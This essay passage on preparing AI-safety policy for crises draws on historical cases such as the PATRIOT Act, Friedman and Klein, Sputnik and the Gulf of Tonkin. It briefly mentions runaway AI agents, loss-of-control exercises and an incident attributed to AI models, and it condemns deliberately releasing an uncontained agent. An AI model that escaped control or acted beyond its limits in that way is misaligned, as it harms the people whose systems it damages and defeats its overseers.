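In an emergency, it helps if people already know who is responsible for bringing them together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes such preparation in several fields. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for reporting dangerous outbreaks. The IAEA gives governments standard terms for how serious a nuclear incident is, so they don't have to argue about wording during one. In the United States, particular federal agencies are responsible for convening the owners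 and operators in each sector of critical infrastructure.

The speed of the Chernobyl conventions is the best evidence that standing bodies help, and INPO shows that a body founded after one accident can be useful after the next. But a standing body can't make its members want an agreement, as WHO found after Ebola. It also has to pay its staff through years without a crisis, when it is an easy target for budget cuts.

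AI incidents may also cross sectors. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that compromises safety procedures in biological laboratories. The cybersecurity agency and the health agency might each wait for the other to act. Kagach and Schlie suggest building on the international network of government AI institutes, and note that Britain's was founded to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. These institutes have the technical staff but cannot commit their governments to anything.

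### Promises tied to triggers

Governments and companies can also decide in advance how they will respond to a particular event. This avoids the circularity Gwern complained about, and it may help people cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each expected the others to give too little, so their own contribution seemed pointless.

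He proposes a public register of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each one, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Suppose an AI company plans to have its cloud provider cut off a runaway agent, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Whoever runs the register could point out the conflict years before such an emergency.

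Nobody has tried this for AI. Mengesha explains that companies may resist because vague plans leave them free to bargain with regulators and competitors, while the benefits of a precise plan go mostly to other people. A trigger that is too sensitive will cause false alarms until people ignore it, and one that is too lax will let harm build up unnoticed. Companies may also write themselves exceptions. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

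One remedy is a bond that a company loses if it breaks its promise, but the bond has to be large. A company that would lose $300 million by pausing a model saves $250 million if it breaks its promise and forfeits a $50 million bond. Mengesha thinks just making the plans visible might achieve a good deal without any legal obligation. That seems plausible for cooperation between a company and its cloud provider, since both want to avoid confusion, but less plausible for a promise to give up revenue.

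### The first 72 hours

Kagach and Schlie want campaigners to have a plan for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month after an event. The plan would settle who writes the public explanation, who briefs politicians, which policy they ask for and which foreign counterparts they call. Kagach and Schlie imagine clear proof that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. In that case, governments might have agreed to stop the riskiest research on viruses, or expanded their own programmes and kept quieter about them. Kagach and Schlie think the result would have depended largely on whether someone was ready with a credible interpretation and a specific request.

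The hurry comes from the claim that communications research consistently finds that people see an event either as a single failure or as a sign of a wider problem, and that the leading media largely settle which view people take within 48 to 72 hours. This finding is attributed to Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar, but neither scholar's best-known work on framing supports the 48-to-72-hour figure.

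For *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar showed people television news reports and asked them who was responsible for problems such as poverty and crime. Some reports followed one person's story, and others described general conditions. People who saw an individual story were more likely to hold individuals responsible and less likely to blame society or the government, though the effect varied by issue. This supports the claim that the type of story matters, but the experiments didn't test how quickly a story's framing becomes fixed.

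Entman compared American coverage of two airliners shot down by mistake, a Korean one by the Soviet Union in 1983 and an Iranian one by the US Navy in 1988. The media treated the first as a moral outrage and the second mostly as a technical problem. He thought official statements explained much of the difference. That is a good reason to reach officials early, but comparing two events can't establish a 72-hour limit.

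It is also unclear when the 72 hours would start. The Chernobyl reactor exploded two days before Swedish workers detected the radiation. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so a campaigner explaining the event within 72 hours of the announcement would have been guessing who was responsible. A plan should therefore include a second round of explanation for when investigators find the cause.

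Rehearsals can show whether a plan would work. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants had to respond quickly to a loss of control at an AI company. The institute concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends comprehensive emergency protocols. Exercises are good at revealing that two agencies each expect the other to lead, or that nobody has the right contact details. They provide less evidence that a group would do better in a real emergency, which may look nothing like the one it rehearsed.

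### What is a draft worth?

A rough calculation can help a group decide how much of its effort to put into preparation. Let p be the chance of a window in any year, T the number of years for which a draft stays usable, and V the value of the measure. Let a₀ be the chance that a government adopts the measure in a window without preparation, and a₁ the chance with it. If only the first window counts, preparation gains

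G = [1 − (1 − p)^T] × (a₁ − a₀) × V

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a window each year, preparation raises the chance that a measure is adopted during a window from 5 to 15 per cent, and the measure is worth 100 units. The chance of at least one window in five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, so a draft that stays usable for five years adds 0.41 × 0.10 × 100, or about 4.1 units of expected value. A draft that lasts only two years adds 1.9. Keeping a two-year draft current for another three years is worthwhile if the revisions use up less than the extra 2.2 units.

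These numbers are invented, so it is more useful to see how the answer changes when one of them does.

| Change to the five-year example | Gain in units |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.1 |
| Draft usable for ten years | 6.5 |
| Chance of a window 5% a year | 2.3 |
| Chance of a window 20% a year | 6.7 |
| Measure worth 50 units | 2.0 |
| Preparation raises adoption to 6% | 0.4 |
| Preparation raises adoption to 25% | 8.2 |

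The gain from preparation doubles if the measure is twice as valuable, or if preparation raises the chance of adoption by twice as many percentage points. Raising that chance from 5 to 15 per cent is worth as much as raising it from 45 to 55. Doubling the chance of a window, or the time the draft stays usable, less than doubles the gain, because the first window may come early anyway. The effect of preparation on adoption is probably the most important number here and the hardest to estimate. Floods and elections give some idea of how often windows open, but there is no comparable record of what would have happened to the same measures without preparation.

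Counting only the first window slightly understates the gain. If the group could reuse the same draft after each failed attempt, with at most one window a year, the five-year gain would be about 4.8 units.

The group should also compare preparation with its alternatives. Suppose the same effort put into ordinary lobbying would raise the chance of adoption by one percentage point every year, whether or not a window opens. Over five years, lobbying would gain about 4.9 units, more than the 4.1 from preparation. If lobbying added only half a point a year, it would gain about 2.5, and preparation would be better. The two would gain the same amount if lobbying added about 0.83 points a year. Elmore and her critics could use a calculation like this to find out how much they disagree.

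The value of each kind of preparation also depends on the others. Suppose a government will adopt a measure only if investigators find the cause in time, a well-placed politician sponsors the measure, and the text is ready. If these have independent chances of 90, 10 and 60 per cent, the chance of adoption is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 5.4 per cent. Guaranteeing that the text is ready raises the chance of adoption only to 9 per cent. Raising the chance of finding a sponsor from 10 to 30 per cent raises it to 16.2 per cent, even with no more work on the text, so in this example a group of lawyers would help more by meeting politicians than by improving the draft.

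## What can go wrong when people prepare to use a crisis?

A group can be right to keep its draft proposal up to date and still misjudge whether the proposal is good. Opponents would ordinarily have months to find the flaws, but in a crisis they may have days, and a bad proposal that is ready can pass as easily as a good one.

### Friedman and Klein

In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman made a well-known case for preparing for a crisis. He thought only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He therefore thought writers like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until they become politically possible.

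Friedman's argument doesn't depend on tricking anyone. If nobody has worked out an alternative, people in a crisis can only improvise or carry on with whatever has just failed. He also thought experience changes minds more than books do. Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly, and Ronald Reagan won in 1980 with essentially the same platform. Friedman attributed the difference to people's experience of inflation, high taxes and disappointing government programmes.

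In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein reads the same passage as describing a method. In her account, free-market reformers use coups, wars and natural disasters to push through measures that people would normally refuse but are too frightened or too busy surviving to resist. Her best point is that these measures can lack the consent of the people they affect. Within three months of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the state of Louisiana took over most of New Orleans's public schools, and it later turned nearly all of them into charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. Friedman had called the disaster an opportunity to reform the city's schools. Many residents might have agreed with him, but they were living in other cities and had little say.

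Klein's other cases vary in how well they support her theory. Chile fits her account of preparation well. Economists, many of them trained at the University of Chicago, wrote a thick plan known as "the Brick" before the 1973 coup, and Augusto Pinochet's government later adopted much of it. But his government tortured its opponents, so it didn't need them to be disoriented. Britain is a weaker case, because Margaret Thatcher won an election in 1979 and began her economic programme well before the Falklands War of 1982. Even a reviewer in Socialist Viewpoint, a left-wing magazine, finds it hard to identify a British shock like Chile's. China's market reforms began in 1978 and slowed for a time after the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, which is roughly the opposite of what Klein's theory predicts.

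She also misuses a quotation. According to Reason's *A Crock of a Doctrine*, Klein writes that Friedman expected sudden economic changes to provoke psychological reactions that "facilitate the adjustment". In his 1975 letter to Pinochet, Friedman actually said that people would adjust more easily if the government told them fully about the measures in advance. (Of course, telling people about a policy is different from letting them reject it.)

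Many of these objections come from Johan Norberg's *The Klein Doctrine*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sympathetic to Friedman's ideas. But the dates are the same whoever points them out, and Econbrowser's *Naomi Klein's Brand* (2023) also calls Klein's core theses off-target, though it shares several of her political concerns.

Friedman's record doesn't support a simple theory either. His book listed fourteen government activities he thought unjustified. By 1982, after two decades that included the Vietnam War and two oil shocks, the United States had abolished only one of them, military conscription. Crises have also produced programmes he disliked, such as much of the New Deal. Klein and Friedman mostly discuss crises that ended in reform, so we can't tell from their work how often a prepared minority gets its way. Klein's narrower worry that a crisis can take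 away people's chance to object still holds.

### Six weeks in 2001

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Senate passed a first set of anti-terrorism measures after about half an hour of debate, as Wong (2005) recounts in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*. Attorney General John Ashcroft delivered a larger proposal on 19 September. He spent an hour and three quarters with the Senate Judiciary Committee, and hadn't answered its members' written questions by the final vote. The Senate's leaders skipped the usual committee stage, and the two chambers never held a formal conference to reconcile their bills. On 25 October the committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy, opened the debate by saying that the Senate would pass the bill that day, and it passed by 98 votes to 1.

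Some of the ideas in the 2001 bill were older than the attacks. In 1995 Senator Joseph Lieberman had proposed allowing emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases, along with a definition of domestic terrorism very similar to the bill's. The Senate set his amendment aside, and Ashcroft was among the senators who voted to do so, as Leahy reminded his colleagues in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001).

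There is nothing wrong with reconsidering a rejected idea after nearly 3,000 people have died. The attacks were evidence that terrorism was dangerous, but they didn't show that this power would have stopped them. Wong says neither Congress nor the administration systematically examined whether the new powers were necessary or would work.

Wong also overstates the administration's role by calling the act entirely its creation. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act* describes a Justice Department draft that Congress substantially changed. Leahy listed ten improvements, including rules against money laundering and funding for FBI translators.

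The act's most controversial provision, section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. In 2013 the public learned that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. According to Brookings (2016), Congress had wanted to help investigators pursue named suspects. More careful drafting might have prevented the bulk collection, which fits Elster's worry about writing rules in a hurry. But Congress renewed section 215 several times in calmer years, so haste is only part of the explanation.

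### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs describes a ratchet effect in which government expands during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but usually stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials and businesses come to depend on the new arrangements, and the public gets used to them. For example, the United States began withholding income tax from most people's wages in 1943 to pay for the war, and still does. Milton Friedman helped design the system as a young Treasury economist and later wished the country could get rid of it.

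Spending figures give the theory only mixed support. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, but fell to between 11 and 12 per cent by 1948, a very small lasting increase for such a large war. The Depression left a larger one, from under 4 per cent in 1930 to about 10 per cent in 1940. Government can also grow without a crisis. In Sweden, government spending roughly doubled as a share of the economy between 1960 and 1980, a peaceful and mostly prosperous period.

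Higgs could reasonably answer that spending is a poor measure, because he cares more about how much authority governments have. But a list of surviving powers doesn't prove a ratchet unless we also count the powers that ended. American wartime rationing and most price controls, for example, were gone by the end of 1947. The ratchet is better understood as something that happens to some powers, and it would be useful to know which ones.

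### Abuse of emergency powers

Rafael Trujillo had just become president of the Dominican Republic when a hurricane devastated its capital. He declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and dominated the country until his death in 1961. Few cases are this extreme, but governments do break the rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and classified 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Some governments had no right to declare the emergency, while others exceeded their powers or kept them too long. Unlawful emergencies were more likely under autocratic governments, and more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

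Emergencies are also associated with the decline of democracy. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure to 75 per cent. If a democracy normally had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year, its chance under a state of emergency would be about 6 per cent by the first estimate and 7 per cent by the second.

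An emergency may be a symptom of a democracy in trouble as well as a cause of further decline. In established democracies, emergencies declared over domestic conflicts have coincided with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters haven't. This suggests that the underlying conflict causes some of the decline.

Data on natural disasters from 1990 to 2011 don't support the idea that broader emergency powers save lives, which might have justified these risks. Disasters tended to kill more people in countries whose constitutions gave governments more emergency powers, even allowing for how many people each disaster affected. The pattern was similar whether or not the government declared an emergency, so it would be rash to blame the use of the powers.

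### The response to Sputnik

A warning can also lead people to do more of what is dangerous. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans inferred that a country that could put a satellite into orbit could also reach them with a nuclear missile. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act. Supporters of federal aid to education, who had failed for years to get a general programme through Congress, now presented such aid as defence.

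Much of this was useful, but fear of falling behind also contributed to the arms race. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap". By September 1961, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the hundreds in some earlier forecasts. The United States continued a large build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

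The United States and the Soviet Union were already developing missiles before Sputnik, so the launch didn't start their race. But after it, those who wanted more missiles had plans ready too. People who prepare for a warning about AI therefore can't assume that it will lead to restraint, and this reason is separate from the theoretical argument that rivals may race on regardless. A group that wants restraint should expect others to present the same event as proof that their country must go faster, and should have an answer prepared.

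### False alarms and manufactured incidents

People who warn of a disaster risk being ignored the next time if it doesn't come. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American areas with different records of false tornado warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little sign of a "crying wolf" effect among residents of the Carolinas who had to decide whether to flee two hurricanes in 1996. Perhaps people are more forgiving of false alarms when they can watch the storm approach and see why the forecast was uncertain.

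Even an accurate forecaster can seem to raise false alarms. If a group issues ten independent warnings, each correctly giving a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance that no disaster follows is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The group can partly protect its credibility by publishing the probabilities and saying beforehand what would count against its view.

Some people concerned about AI think their colleagues already overstate weak evidence. If they describe an ambiguous experiment as a clear one, journalists and rival researchers will read the experiment too, and may then doubt the next result, even if it is much stronger. The exaggeration can seem like a minor wrong to someone who believes that everyone may die.

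Having a proposal ready makes it more tempting to act on a crisis before checking the facts. In the spring of 1964, officials in the Johnson administration drafted a congressional resolution to authorise military action in Southeast Asia. North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August, and two days later the navy reported a second attack. The commander at the scene soon expressed doubts about the second attack, which almost certainly never happened. On 7 August Congress passed a resolution with only two senators opposed, and President Johnson used it to justify a much larger war.

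Officials may have believed the first reports, but they had a text ready and an opportunity that might not last, which gave them little reason to wait. A plan for the first 72 hours after an AI incident creates the same pressure, so it should specify what the group must confirm before making any statement.

Deliberately provoking an incident would be much worse. Someone could release a badly contained AI agent to show how dangerous such agents are, but the people whose systems it damaged would be real victims. If the plan came out, AI companies could also dismiss later accidents as stunts.

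### What happened to the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, are the most common remedy for hasty laws. Congress set sixteen sections of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, although the administration had tried to remove the clause. The clause did not cover other disputed powers, including secret searches of homes and the power to demand records through "national security letters" without a judge's approval. Government audits later found widespread misuse of those letters, according to the Cato Institute's *Leashing the Surveillance State*.

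In 2006 Congress made fourteen of the Patriot Act's sixteen temporary sections permanent, according to *A Legal Analysis of the Reauthorized Patriot Act (CRS)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

Leahy said in a 2005 statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had urged renewing some of them for four more years instead. The other two of the sixteen sections, section 215 and the one on roving wiretaps, kept an expiry date, as did a 2004 provision on "lone wolf" terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists what followed.

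| Deadline | What Congress did |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2009 | Extended the provisions for two months |
| February 2010 | Extended them for a year |
| February 2011 | Extended them for three months |
| May 2011 | Extended them for four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them with new limits |
| December 2019 | Extended them for three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them expire |

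For years, when the surveillance powers were due to expire, Congress mostly just extended the deadline. It reformed them in 2015, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked documents about the bulk collection of phone records. Legislators can't review a power properly if they don't know how the government is using it, so an expiry date works much better with compulsory reporting.

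The final lapse shows that an expiry date can end powers even when both chambers of Congress vote to renew them. Each chamber passed a renewal in 2020, the Senate by 80 to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020), but they never agreed on the same text. If the provisions had been permanent, that disagreement would have left them in force. After the lapse, the government could still use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

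Deadlines can also cause the same haste they were meant to correct. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the House passed its 2020 renewal days before the provisions expired, with no committee revisions or floor amendments.

There seems to be little comparative research on expiry dates in emergency laws. The nearest evidence comes from the 36 American states that adopted laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s to close government agencies unless legislators renewed them. About a third of those states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because reviewing the agencies took so much work, and most of the agencies that closed were minor. An expiry date would probably prompt some amendments, but not end a power that has influential supporters.

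### Other safeguards

Legislators can begin with steps that are easy to undo. After an AI accident, they might order companies to keep all records of their agents' activity for ninety days, which costs little and preserves evidence for a better law. A new licensing system is harder to reverse, because licensed companies will want to keep out unlicensed competitors. But reversible steps may not be enough if waiting could allow a catastrophe, and a cautious government may then have to do something drastic before it has all the evidence.

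Another safeguard is to require approval after the fact, but much depends on what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under a 1976 US law, presidents can declare national emergencies and renew them each year, and since the 1980s Congress has needed the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end one. Presidents have kept the 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than forty years. If emergencies ended after thirty days unless Congress approved them, the president would have to win that approval.

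However, governments can break approval rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. Some governments may have ignored that chamber because they expected it to refuse. The difference also arises partly because a government can break this rule only if its constitution contains it.

Publishing a proposal early gives opponents time to find mistakes and write alternatives. Friedman's programme was on sale for about eighteen years before Reagan took office, whereas the public couldn't read the Brick until 1992. But publication also helps opponents organise. A group that keeps its draft secret for this reason should ask whether it is relying on the disorientation that Klein describes.

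Wide participation is hard to arrange in six weeks, so most of it has to happen before the crisis or afterwards. Before a crisis, the drafters could consult those a new law would burden, such as small software firms that would have to comply with rules written for large AI companies. Afterwards, reviewers could hear from people the new law had affected. Neither guarantees agreement, as Chile's constitutional assembly found.

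### When is it legitimate to use a window?

A proposal adopted in a crisis can still be legitimate. The 1938 drug law followed more than a hundred deaths, but its main bill had been before Congress for five years, and the new safety requirement addressed the cause of those deaths. Opponents could speak and vote, and later legislators could amend the law. Pinochet's economic programme met almost none of these conditions, whatever one thinks of its results. The PATRIOT Act falls in between. An elected Congress passed it, but many members didn't know what it contained, and much of it applied to investigations unrelated to terrorism.

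It also helps to imagine an opponent using the same methods. Someone who would object if gun-rights groups rushed a bill through after a shooting, with no hearings and no expiry date, should be uneasy about doing the same for AI safety. The test is whether the procedure would be acceptable to someone who doesn't yet know which side will be ready first, even if some proposals are better than others.

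Some people will have proposals ready for a crisis even if others refuse to prepare in order to avoid these problems. Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023) condemns Friedman's programme but says he was right about crises, and cites the 1973 oil shock as the one that gave his ideas their chance. If his opponents had accepted his theory earlier, they might have had better alternatives ready.

The argument that "someone else will do it" has limits, because it can excuse almost anything. It is a good reason to write a proposal in advance, but not to exaggerate an incident or hide what the proposal would do. The argument also applies to people who mainly want to prevent a bad law. Leahy began writing his own bill within days of the September 11 attacks, so when Ashcroft brought the administration's proposals to the Capitol, Leahy had an outline to give him in return. He couldn't stop the surveillance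 powers from passing, but he and his colleagues got some limits on them, including the expiry dates.
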